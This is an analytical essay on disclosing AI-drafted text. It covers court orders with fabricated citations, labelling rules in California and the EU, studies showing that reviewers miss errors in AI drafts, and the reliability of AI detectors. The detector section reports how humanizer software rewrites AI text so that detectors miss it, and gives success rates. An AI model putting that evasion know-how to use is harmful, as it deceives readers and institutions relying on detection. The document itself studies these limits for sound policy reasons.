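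In January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, ruled that an insurer should cover an autistic child's treatment costs, and quoted his exchange with ChatGPT in the ruling. In 2024 Colombia's Constitutional Court found that he hadn't handed over his role as judge to ChatGPT, because he had used it after reaching his decision. The court could review this because Padilla's openness let it see which reasons were his. It also called on judges to be open about their use of AI.

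Laws fall somewhere between speeches and rulings. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on water meters, and Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed it, revealed afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. The ordinance was no less the members' own, since they had the text in front of them when they voted, but not knowing its origin cost them the chance to read it more suspiciously.

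### Two withdrawn orders and a health report

In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out serious errors. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals's opinion in a securities case misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and contained quotations that didn't exist. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in schools. His order named parties who weren't in the case, quoted words that weren't in the law, and relied on statements by people who didn't appear in the record.

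Wingate at first attributed the problems to clerical error. Both judges explained more fully in October, after Senator Charles Grassley wrote to them. Neals said an intern had broken his rules by using ChatGPT for research. Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Each said the draft had gone out before the usual checks.

Neals then replaced a spoken ban on generative AI with a written one. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft, and staff to attach printed copies of the cases it cites. Under interim guidance for all federal courts from the end of July 2025, judges should not delegate core functions such as deciding cases, and users should verify whatever AI produces and consider whether to disclose its use. Individual courts decide the details.

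These measures are mostly about accuracy, and checking printed copies of cases should catch invented ones. But the worst feature of the Mississippi order was that no judge could have weighed its reasons, because the evidence behind them didn't exist. If Wingate had a sound basis for his decision, the order didn't contain it. A draft with real citations and someone else's reasoning would pass the new checks, and the same defect would be much harder to see.

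In May 2025 the Make America Healthy Again commission, led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, published a report on children's health. The news site NOTUS found that several of the studies it cited didn't exist. The report listed Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, as lead author of a paper she hadn't written. The Washington Post found that some of the report's links contained a marker left by OpenAI's software. The White House called the problems formatting issues and released a corrected version without saying whether anyone had used AI.

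A commission's report isn't presented as one person's writing, so AI drafting alone would have misled few readers. The invented sources did mislead them, because readers assume that somebody consulted a cited study and based the claim on it. Replacing those sources with real studies afterwards leaves it unclear whether the commission had evidence for its conclusions when it reached them.

### What governments tell their own staff

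The Interior Ministry published Germany's federal guidelines on AI in 2025, and Wildberger's ministry, the BMDS, now hosts them. They forbid staff to pass responsibility for decisions to an AI system. People should be able to recognise when they are dealing directly with AI or with results that nobody has checked. A text normally needs no label once staff have checked its substance, wording and quality. The government considers this consistent with Article 50 of the AI Act, which contains a similar exemption. But as the Left Party members pointed out, the guidelines also say that openness about AI can strengthen public trust, especially in external communication. An official can therefore follow the labelling rule while ignoring the advice on openness, which is roughly what happened with the guest articles.

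Some German authorities are stricter. According to the annex to the government's answer, the Finance Ministry's staff rules include labelling duties and make each employee personally responsible for the text. A finance official may therefore have to label a text that a colleague in another ministry could send without a label.

Canada's federal guide to generative AI goes further: staff should identify content they have produced with generative AI and notify people who are dealing with an AI tool. A separate directive requires departments to give notice and explain the outcome when software makes or helps make administrative decisions. These rules apply to federal departments, not to a provincial legislator like Oliver.

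Britain's approach to disclosure focuses on the tools. Its AI Playbook (2025) asks departments to be open about where they use AI, and central departments have to publish records of systems that significantly influence decisions or deal directly with the public. Those records probably wouldn't include a minister's speech that an aide drafted with a chatbot. The guidance for judges in England and Wales also requires little disclosure. Judges are personally responsible for what they issue, but they generally needn't describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. In California, by contrast, a state law, SB 524, requires police officers to disclose when AI helped to write a report.

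The German exemption is reasonable for a speech or a leaflet, where checking is most of what matters. It is too generous for decisions, because an official can check a draft without having reasons for the decision. For example, an official can read a refusal letter, find nothing wrong with it and sign it without asking whether the application should succeed.

An official making a decision should settle the outcome and note the main reasons before any software drafts the text. If AI then writes much of it, the official should tell the person affected, and also say who made the decision and how to challenge it. One or two lines would do: "I decided this application on the grounds below. AI helped to draft this letter." A judge could put the same information in a footnote, which would give the losing side a reason to check the citations. Both of the flawed orders came to light through such checks.

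A minister's office could publish a short standing statement on how it uses AI in speeches, and tell editors about its AI use whenever it submits an article. Letters to constituents need more judgement. An AI-drafted reply explaining the rules on bin collection can go out like any other stock letter. But a mayor writing to a family that has lost someone in a flood should find the words herself, or phone, as a doctor should with bad news.

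## When should text that a person has checked still carry a label?

German federal officials don't normally have to label an AI-drafted text once somebody has checked it. Two larger laws have a similar review exemption, which removes the need for a label if a person has checked the text and takes responsibility for it. California's covers messages to patients, and the European Union's covers published text about public affairs. Both rest on the idea that a proper check gives readers most of the protection a label would. That is a reasonable hope when the concern is factual accuracy, although reviewers miss many errors. It is much less true of a message that people value as a sign of somebody's attention.

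### California's rule for messages to patients

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. Each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must appear prominently at the beginning of a letter or email, stay on the screen throughout an online chat or video, and be spoken at both the start and the end of a phone call. Messages about appointments, bills and other office business need no disclaimer.

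Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The law doesn't define "reviewed", set a minimum standard for it or require a record of it, and the reviewer doesn't have to be the patient's own doctor.

An earlier version of the bill, the California Legislature's *CA AB3030*, covered tools that "generate responses for health care providers to communicate with patients", which comes close to describing MyChart's drafting feature. Under the enacted version, a hospital with that feature doesn't have to label messages as long as a clinician reads each draft before sending it. The law therefore applies mostly to messages that software sends on its own, such as a chatbot's explanation of a test result. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) records the board's support for the bill, which legislators had by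 then limited to messages containing clinical information.

### Europe's rule for published text

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or alter text, and publishes the result to inform the public "on matters of public interest", to disclose that AI generated or altered it. The text is exempt if it has both had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million, or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover if that is higher.

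The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explains what these words mean. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the Act's meaning, but the authorities that enforce the Act will presumably follow them.

Human review means "deliberate examination of the substance" by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, and must at least include checking the facts. Correcting the spelling doesn't count, and neither does having an editorial policy, having a second AI system check the text or approving it at a glance. If AI makes a substantive change after the editor has approved the text, the exemption no longer applies unless the editor reviews it again.

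This standard is much stricter than California's. A tired doctor who reads a draft once and sends it could plausibly claim to have "read and reviewed" it, but she would struggle to call that a deliberate examination of its substance.

Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. Readers should be able to find out easily who holds it, and the European Commission allows the contact details to appear in a website's terms and conditions. It doesn't accept terms of use as a place for the AI label, because people often don't read them.

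The voluntary code announced in the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) lets media companies that sign it rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories need a policy that names the responsible person and describes the staff and procedures for review, but they don't have to document individual reviews. An authority can therefore check that a ministry has a review procedure, but may have no way to tell whether anybody followed it for a particular article.

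### Which of four texts do the laws reach?

The table applies both laws to four texts, assuming that AI wrote most of the wording.

| Text | AB 3030 | Article 50(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Homily on a parish website | Doesn't apply | Label if it deals with a matter of public interest, unless reviewed |
| Doctor's portal message about a test result | Label, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed it | Doesn't apply |
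| A child's school report | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Minister's newspaper article | Doesn't apply | Label, unless reviewed and under editorial responsibility |

Homilies are the hardest texts to classify. A parish that posts a homily online has published it, and the European rule covers opinions as well as facts. A homily that only explains the day's Gospel reading probably isn't about a matter of public interest, but one that discusses immigration law probably is, because the European Commission includes politics and the protection of fundamental rights in that category. Neither homily needs a label if the preacher studied the draft properly before using it and the parish takes responsibility for the text.

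Article 50(4) doesn't cover the portal message because private professional correspondence isn't published. But Article 50(1) requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI. The Commission exempts replies that humans have "properly reviewed and sent", and adds that it isn't enough for a human to be able to step in. A European hospital must therefore still tell patients about its chatbot if a nurse supervises it without reading what it sends. In practice, this is close to the Californian rule.

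Neither law covers the school report, even if the teacher never read it. The report goes to one family, so it isn't published, and parents depend on whatever policy the school has chosen.

Article 50(4) covers the kind of newspaper article that Wildberger published in the spring of 2026, before the rule applied. But if a human always checks and decides, as his ministry says, the same articles would probably need no label today. The newspapers wouldn't have to add one either, because they hadn't used the AI themselves. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine*'s ban on AI text in original articles would still apply, and the Commission accepts that professional rules can go further than the Act.

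So if a competent person has checked the text and somebody answers for it, neither law requires a label on any of the four.

### The reasoning behind the exemption

The main argument against labelling checked text is that readers need to know who is responsible if it is wrong, and a doctor who has checked a draft is as responsible for it as for her own prose. A label would only identify the tool that produced the wording, which is of little use to readers.

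Labels would also mean little if they were on everything. The Commission gives the example of a weather service that posts an AI-generated storm warning, which needs a label if nobody has checked it. A safety warning that a public official has approved under the agency's responsibility doesn't need one. Labelling both would not help anyone decide which to trust. Under the exemption, a missing label should mean that a person has checked the warning.

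LexBlog, a legal commentary site, describes AB 3030 as an attempt to reduce health workers' paperwork while making AI use more open and limiting harm. FPF, an American privacy think tank, expects the law's provisions on human involvement to help people avoid "doom loops", presumably endless exchanges with software. Labels tend to lower trust, and a hospital can leave them off only if a clinician reads the drafts. The exemption for checked text therefore gives hospitals a reason to pay for checking, but also a reason to describe a glance as a review.

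All of this depends on the check being a good one.

### How many errors do reviewers catch?

In 2025, researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory had 20 primary-care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area review and edit AI-drafted replies to patients. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, four of the 18 drafts contained serious errors. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

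At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only five noticed the problem with the child. One doctor corrected all four errors, while the other 19 each sent at least one reply with an error in it. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

Between seven and nine doctors sent each flawed draft unedited, and at least four others edited it but left the error in. A hospital that treats edits as proof of review would have counted those edited drafts as carefully checked.

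The study was small. The doctors may have been less careful than usual because the patients were fictitious, or more careful because they were not answering messages between appointments. The study also didn't measure how many of the same doctors would have missed the child's illness if they had written the reply from scratch, so it can't prove that reviewing a draft is worse than writing one. But it does show that "a doctor reviewed this" is weak evidence that a message is safe.

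The researchers think reliable drafts make people less vigilant. Most of the drafts were fine, so the doctors had little reason to expect a bad one. If the researchers are right, the problem will grow as the drafts improve, because a reviewer who finds one error in 500 messages will read the next one less closely than someone who finds one in five.

Experience helps, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings from inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among the very experienced it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. (The researchers had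 made up the suggestions, and real products may be wrong much less often.)

Training doesn't remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions given to half the doctors, and that half scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others. Since all the doctors had taken the course, the trial can't show how they would have done without it.

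A doctor may resist bad advice better if she has already made up her own mind. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer questions about skin conditions, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI led doctors to correct 110 wrong answers and to abandon 23 right ones.

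In 48 cases the doctor started with the right answer and the AI was wrong. The doctor kept the right answer in 31 of them (65%). In the portal simulation, where doctors started from the draft, no more than 35% caught any one error. The tasks were very different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it supports deciding what to say before opening the draft.

Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the cited sources supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the supporting sources at random, so the difference may partly reflect harder questions, which may both attract plausible citations and make doctors less sure of themselves. Still, a draft that looks well supported is probably harder to correct than one that doesn't.

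### Where checking works

Checking works best when the reviewer can compare the text with an independent source. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The reviewer of such a note can compare it with a recording or a memory of the conversation. In one simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note, which would be more than two hours a day for someone writing notes on thirty patients.

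Not everyone checks AI-written text carefully. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, asked 141 users of note-writing software about errors. Of these, 44% found errors in between 10% and 30% of the documentation. Nearly all of the documentation was corrected by 41% of users, and 16% corrected a tenth or less. Some of that 16% may use better software, and half of the users thought the errors were insignificant or minor. But a patient reading her notes can't tell how carefully her doctor checked them.

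Omissions are particularly hard to catch, according to *For the record*, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't on the page. They also seem to be common in AI drafts. Patient Care's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports on a Dartmouth College-led analysis of more than 146,000 portal conversations, which found that the drafts often missed clinical context and that editing them could add to doctors' work.

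None of this makes the exemption unreasonable. Doctors also make mistakes in messages they write themselves, and AI made the doctors in the skin study more accurate overall, so reviewed AI text may well be as accurate, on average, as unaided text. But a patient who reads an unlabelled message bears the risk of an uncaught error without knowing that a particular kind of error is likely. If the parent of the child with diabetes had known that software drafted the reply, she might have written back to ask whether anyone had considered the child's other symptoms. That is a guess, since nobody seems to have tested whether labels help patients catch errors.

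### What a check can't supply

A reviewer can check a draft well for errors without ever asking what the person receiving it needs to hear, because the draft already determines which subjects come up. This is one reason reviewers miss omissions, and why a check doesn't replace a writer's attention to that person.

Suppose a chatbot writes in a school report that Maya "works well in groups and is growing in confidence". Her teacher checks the sentence, thinks it is true and signs the report. Her parents will assume that the teacher noticed Maya's confidence growing and thought it worth mentioning, when the teacher only read the chatbot's sentence and found nothing to disagree with.

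Sincerity is harder still to check. A doctor can compare a dose with the patient's record, but she can test "I was so sorry to hear about your husband" only against her own feelings. If she is sorry, the sentence is sincere when she adopts it. The widow can't tell, because the message would look the same if the doctor had felt nothing and approved it as appropriate. The Commission's standard of review emphasizes expert knowledge and checked facts, which suits a storm warning well but doesn't address sincerity.

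A label can't supply attention or sincerity, as the Vanderbilt email showed, but it can stop readers from counting on them when they are missing. The Duke survey suggests that patients assume the doctor wrote an unlabelled message, so a doctor who reviews an AI draft and sends it without a label doesn't correct that belief.

Text that a person has checked can go without a label if readers mainly want correct information from it and know who is responsible for it. Examples are a leaflet on flood insurance and a reply about a prescription refill. Checked text should still carry a label if AI wrote much of the wording and readers will take that wording as evidence of what the signer thinks, noticed or feels. Examples are a minister's opinion article, comments on a student's essay and a doctor's message about a frightening scan. California's SB 524, which covers police reports, does not exempt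 reports that an officer has reviewed. This seems right, since a police report is supposed to be the officer's own account.

The line is vague. A regulator can ask whether somebody reviewed a text, but would find it much harder to decide whether readers took it as personal. This is a good reason to keep the line out of laws that carry large fines. The vagueness matters less in a hospital's or a diocese's own rules, because the people who write those know their readers and can list the kinds of message they mean.

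### Choosing the words

The simplest label is "AI-generated". The European code provides a free icon that shows the letters "AI" with "generated" or "modified" beside them. When the Commission tested designs in several member states, people noticed and understood the versions with an explicit word more easily. The icon is therefore a good label for text that nobody has checked, and AB 3030's disclaimer serves the same purpose.

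"AI-generated" is a poor label for text that somebody has checked, because readers tend to assume that nobody has. "Modified" doesn't solve this, because it means only that AI changed part of the text.

A label is more accurate if it describes what the person did, such as "AI drafted this and Dr. Lopez reviewed it". The experiments on disclosure showed that this doesn't restore all the trust readers lose when they see a label.

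The more serious problem is that "reviewed" can falsely reassure people. In the portal simulation, 15 of the 20 doctors could have truthfully written "reviewed by" above a message that missed a child's diabetic emergency. Patients may rely more on an answer marked "reviewed" whether or not it is right, much as the doctors in the skin study did with answers that had citations. A specific statement is safer: "AI drafted this reply. I checked the dose against your record." The doctor can't honestly sign that without looking at the record, and the patient can see that the doctor checked only the dose.

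A general notice, on a website or in a letter at the start of the school year, reduces trust the least because few people have it in mind when they read a particular message. For the same reason, it does little to inform them. Where the AI Act requires a label, the European Commission doesn't accept a notice that people can easily miss, and the label must arrive with the text or before it. Experiments on disclosure have mostly put the notice on the text, so there is little evidence on how people treat a general one. But some people overlook even a label on the text, so few are likely to look up a policy page. A general notice is enough for light editing and for routine letters.

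Some organisations may prefer to disclose AI use only when asked. This spares people who don't care from reading a label, and gives those who do care a fuller answer than a label could. On its own, it protects hardly anyone, because recipients rarely suspect AI in a personal message and so have no reason to ask. The organisation also has to be able to answer, and the German government said it had no answer to give about Wildberger's speeches.

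A general notice and disclosure on request work better together. A school could tell parents each September that teachers may use AI to draft the routine parts of reports, that a teacher reads every report before it goes out, and that any parent can ask how their child's report was written. Teachers would then need to record which paragraphs AI had drafted so that they could answer.

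## What can AI detectors show, and what can they not?

A parent who asks whether AI wrote her son's school report may be able to check the school's answer with an AI detector such as Pangram, which DIE ZEIT's reporters used on Karsten Wildberger's speeches. The best detectors almost never flag text from before chatbots existed, and they catch nearly all text copied straight from a chatbot. They are much less useful for a letter that the signer wrote herself and then asked AI to polish.

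### How a detector scores a text

Most companies that sell AI detectors keep their methods secret, so it is easier to start with a detector that anybody can inspect. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) investigated how much AI text had entered written statements to the British parliament and motions in the Swedish one. For each country they took 1,400 texts written before ChatGPT's release, had an AI model summarise each one, and had AI write a new text from each summary.

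Their software then compared the human texts with the AI texts. It gave a weight to every word, and to every pair of neighbouring words, that appeared often enough. The starting weight is:

(count in AI texts − count in human texts) ÷ (count in both)

A word that appears 30 times in the AI texts and 10 times in the human ones starts with a weight of +0.5. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the number of example texts the detector sorts wrongly. To judge a new text, the detector adds up the weights of its words and word pairs, plus a constant, and labels the text AI if the total is zero or more.

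No single word decides a detector's result. One AI-written sample, which promised that the government would keep working with its partners for peace and stability, scored about 13.6 even though some of its words pointed towards a human author. An official could have written something similar in 1995, so such a detector might also flag an official's own writing.

Commercial detectors work on similar principles but are harder to inspect. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tested three of them in mid-2026, Pangram is a neural network trained on human and AI writing. GPTZero measures how surprising a text's word choices are and how much that surprise varies, because chatbots tend to write more evenly than people. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that Pangram's founder has called it a black box, since nobody can trace how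 it reached a verdict. A preacher whose sermon it flags therefore cannot examine or dispute its reasoning.

### Where to set the threshold

A commercial detector typically gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. A higher threshold lowers the false positive rate (the share of human texts flagged), but it also tends to lower the detection rate (the share of AI texts flagged).

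In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) measured the trade-off between wrongly flagging human writing and missing AI writing. They used 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and the same number of AI passages from each of four models. With a threshold of 0.1, the detector Pangram wrongly flagged 0.1% of the human passages and caught 98.6% of the passages by Google's Gemini. With a threshold of 0.9, it flagged no human passages and caught 96.2% of Gemini's.

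One suggested approach is for an institution to decide how many false accusations it can tolerate and then set the detector's threshold to fit. A diocese that might discipline a priest needs a very low limit. A newspaper editor who only wants to know which guest authors to ask about AI can accept a higher one. Only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% without missing many more AI texts.

A detector can also leave some texts unclassified. When Suvanto and colleagues had theirs ignore paragraphs with scores close to zero, they could nearly eliminate false positives on the British statements, but this left 18% of the texts without a classification.

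### The Notre Dame study

In August 2026, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana published *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, which reports a test directly relevant to the difference between AI authorship and AI assistance. They collected 642 abstracts (the summaries at the start of research papers) from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013–15 and 336 from 2023–25.

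Gemini 3 Flash, an AI model, polished each abstract, separately polished it with access to the full article, and wrote a new one from the article alone. Pangram and GPTZero scored every version with a threshold of 0.5. The researchers then put everything through a commercial humanizer, software that rewrites AI text to keep detectors from flagging it, and scored it all again. The table shows the share of texts that each detector flagged.

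| Text | Pangram, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 0% | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Original polished by AI | 64.4% | 37.6% | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| New abstract written by AI | 97.4% | 84.3% | 97.3% | 85.1% |
| All three AI versions after the humanizer | 1.5% | 4.0% | 3.4% | 3.9% |

None of the original abstracts from 2013–15 were flagged, so there were no false positives among them, since nobody was writing abstracts with a chatbot then. The flags on recent originals may or may not be errors, because some of the writers probably used AI and nobody recorded which.

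Theology had the most flags. Pangram flagged 26.6% of recent theology abstracts and 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts, while GPTZero flagged 15.2% and 1.1%. Karr and colleagues found that texts with more long words and academic vocabulary scored higher, and they tell institutions to expect more flags outside the sciences. Detectors may misclassify theologians' ordinary prose as AI-written, but that can't be the whole explanation, because neither detector flagged any of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013–15. Many theologians may have had AI polish their prose. Polishing also seems easier to detect in theology, where Pangram flagged 92.4% of the recent abstracts that Gemini had polished, compared with 69.9% in computer science.

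The polished abstracts matter most for clergy, doctors and teachers, because they resemble the work of someone who writes a text and then asks a chatbot to improve it. The detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of them, and moving the threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 made little difference to the recent ones. Gemini had instructions to make the abstract sound better and to change at least something. That goes well beyond correcting spelling, so these figures don't show what happens to people who only use a spelling checker. A flag on a polished text may be right about the wording, but it misleads readers who take it to mean that AI supplied the argument.

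After the AI versions were run through the humanizer, the detectors flagged 4% or fewer of them. Karr and colleagues conclude that people who edit honestly with AI run a higher risk of punishment than people who try to evade detection, and that a detector's score should never be the only evidence of misconduct. That seems right, although the humanizer result may not hold elsewhere. When Jabarian and Imas tried a different humanizer, Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most kinds of text.

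*Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) uses the October 2026 results of a public leaderboard that runs 11 humanizers against seven detectors. The average "human" score that the detectors gave the output ranged from 13% for one humanizer to 96% for another. The brand that scored 13% had defeated both detectors at Notre Dame. The two tests used different texts and probably different software versions, and companies can update their detectors without telling anyone, so results for humanizers go out of date quickly.

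Humanizers can also introduce errors into a text. Each of the 11 tools changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted passage in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Most of the changes were to quotations, many of them only sample phrases, but 10 of the 11 tools altered a number or name in at least a fifth of the documents. Each tool was tested on only about 20 documents, so the percentages are rough. A doctor who checked a message and then ran it through a humanizer would have to check it again.

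### Testing a thousand sermons

Even an accurate detector can lead to many wrong accusations when AI drafted few of the texts it tests. Suppose a diocese tests 1,000 sermons, 100 of them drafted entirely by AI. Assume the detector catches 97% of those, Pangram's rate on abstracts that AI wrote from scratch, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 97 of the AI sermons and 9 of the other 900, so about 92% of its flags would be correct.

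The result depends on how common AI drafting is, and on whether anybody uses a humanizer:

| Sermons that AI drafted, out of 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97 | 9 | 92% |
| 100, all put through a humanizer | about 3 | 9 | 25% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 10 | 49% |

If the sermons were humanized, three out of four accusations would be wrong. If AI had drafted only ten sermons, a flag from the same detector would be about as informative as a coin toss.

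The Notre Dame study found no false positives among 306 older abstracts, but a true rate of up to about 1% is still plausible. At that rate, each abstract would have a 99% chance of not being flagged, and the chance that none of the 306 would be flagged is 0.99^306, or about 5%.

The true rate for such prose is probably lower. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 older human passages in Epoch AI's test, although a third detector, Originality.ai, flagged 19. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 200 human texts. In the largest check, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. Among applicants who applied before ChatGPT was available, Pangram flagged at least one essay from 0.3%, and GPTZero, at its strictest setting, from 0.8%. Each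 applicant submitted several essays, so the rate per essay was lower.

None of these tests used sermons. They are trustworthy because they used old texts, but for the same reason they can't show how often detectors wrongly flag people who write unaided in 2026 after years of reading chatbot prose. Nobody knows that rate. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that words AI overuses have become more common in news writing, while comparable words have not. Some of the increase surely comes from AI text, but some may come from journalists who have picked up the vocabulary. Until somebody measures this, a cautious upper limit on the false positive rate seems sensible.

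A small false positive rate also adds up for someone who writes every week. At a rate of 1%, a preacher who writes 50 sermons a year without AI has about a 39% chance of at least one false flag that year, if the errors are independent. If the errors instead come from a preacher's style, most preachers will never be falsely flagged and a few will be flagged repeatedly.

The example still makes the detector look more accurate than it is, because it assumes that none of the other 900 preachers used AI. Suppose 200 of them wrote their own sermons and had AI polish the prose. If the detector flagged 80% of these, the Notre Dame rate, that would add 160 flags. AI would then have drafted only 97 of the 264 flagged sermons, and the preachers would have written the rest themselves. For a diocese that cares whether AI drafted a sermon or only polished it, polishing is a much bigger source of error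 than false positives on unaided text.

### Short messages, spoken words and second languages

Doctors' messages are often too short to test reliably. A reply like "Sure, will send it over now" contains almost nothing for a detector to measure. On human passages under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found false positive rates of up to 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero, depending on the kind of text. GPTZero also missed up to 13% of the very short AI-written product reviews, and Originality.ai gave no score for some passages.

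Sermons usually provide plenty of text for a detector to analyze. The median American sermon is 5,502 words long and the median Catholic homily is 1,847, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *In the Beginning Was the Word*. But many preachers speak from notes, and often the only full text is a transcript. Suvanto and colleagues left out transcribed speeches because they keep traces of spontaneous talk that are hard to get AI to imitate for the training examples. A detector that works well on manuscripts may do much worse on transcribed sermons.

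Long texts also give a detector more chances to be wrong if one suspicious paragraph is enough to flag the whole text. Suvanto and colleagues' detector flagged 0.1% of the British statements from 2021 when they ran it on whole statements, but 2.4% when they ran it on each paragraph. ChatGPT didn't exist yet, so these were presumably all mistakes. Isley and colleagues also found many more false positives when they counted "mixed" verdicts (part human, part AI) as AI use. The "mixed" results for Wildberger's speeches would therefore be weaker evidence of AI use than Pangram's rating of one speech as almost wholly AI, but his ministry confirmed that staff used AI.

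Much official and pastoral writing, such as condolence letters, school reports and ministers' statements, reuses set phrases that chatbots have learned from the same kinds of writing. It is unclear how often this leads detectors to flag human writing as AI-generated, but the error rate does vary with the kind of text. In Epoch AI's test, Originality.ai wrongly flagged 10% of the human-written fiction and 1% of the human-written blog posts.

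Detectors also miss more AI text when it imitates a particular person's style. All three caught at least 99% of the passages AI wrote from a plain request, but missed between 10% and 18% of those that imitated a given author. A speechwriting office wants its drafts to sound like the minister, so a detector could miss AI-written drafts even if nobody was trying to hide anything.

In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues reported that the detectors of the time wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. Isley and colleagues, using newer commercial detectors on essays from before ChatGPT, found no higher false positive rate for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test. A school that uses an older or free detector can't assume its results will be similar.

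But people writing in a second language have more reason to ask AI for help. In the 2025 applications, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones, even though the programme banned AI. A priest who writes a homily in his third language and has a chatbot smooth the grammar has done most of the work himself, but a detector is quite likely to flag the homily.

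### Can experienced readers tell?

Most people can't recognise AI writing. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 participants rated human and AI news texts almost identically. Dibia cites six experiments with 4,600 participants in which accuracy was 50–52%, and an earlier study in which training raised it only to about 55%.

People who regularly write with AI can spot AI text much better than people who rarely do. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid freelancers to judge articles, half of them written by AI. Four people who rarely or never wrote with AI caught 57% of the AI articles but wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, and still rated their certainty at about four out of five. The majority vote of five regular users was wrong about only one of 300 articles.

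The five panel members differed in accuracy more than their combined vote shows. One caught only 17% of the articles by a newer model, and none once a humanizer had rewritten them, while another wrongly flagged 23% of the human articles in the final round. A school that relied on one confident colleague could judge texts badly even if she used AI constantly. The AI models dated from 2024, so the panel might find current ones harder to detect.

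Admissions officers fall between the two groups. Isley and colleagues asked five of them to judge up to 100 essays each, and treated GPTZero's labels as correct. Given one AI essay and one human essay, the officers would have rated the AI one as more likely to be AI about 70% of the time. Of the essays they suspected of being AI, GPTZero labelled about a third as human. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for quality, so some applicants who hadn't used AI may have lost marks because of the suspicion.

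None of these readers knew the writer. A congregation that has heard the same preacher for twenty years can compare a sermon with her earlier ones, and may well notice when she starts to sound different. But preachers also change when they are ill, grieving or reading a new author, so a difference is a reason to ask her about it and doesn't prove anything by itself.

### Watermarks and other marks

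AI companies can make detection easier by watermarking text as their software produces it. An AI model usually has several reasonable choices for the next word, and a watermark nudges those choices according to a hidden pattern. Readers don't notice the pattern, but software that has the pattern can test for it. The test needs a fairly long text, because a short one can match by chance. Files can also carry digitally signed metadata that records where the content came from.

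The EU's AI Act requires the company that provides an AI system, not the doctor or minister who uses it, to add such marks. According to the law firm Freshfields' guide *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), this duty has applied since 2 December 2026 to systems already on the market before August. The Act exempts AI that only assists with standard editing, but detectors can't reliably tell that kind of help from other AI use.

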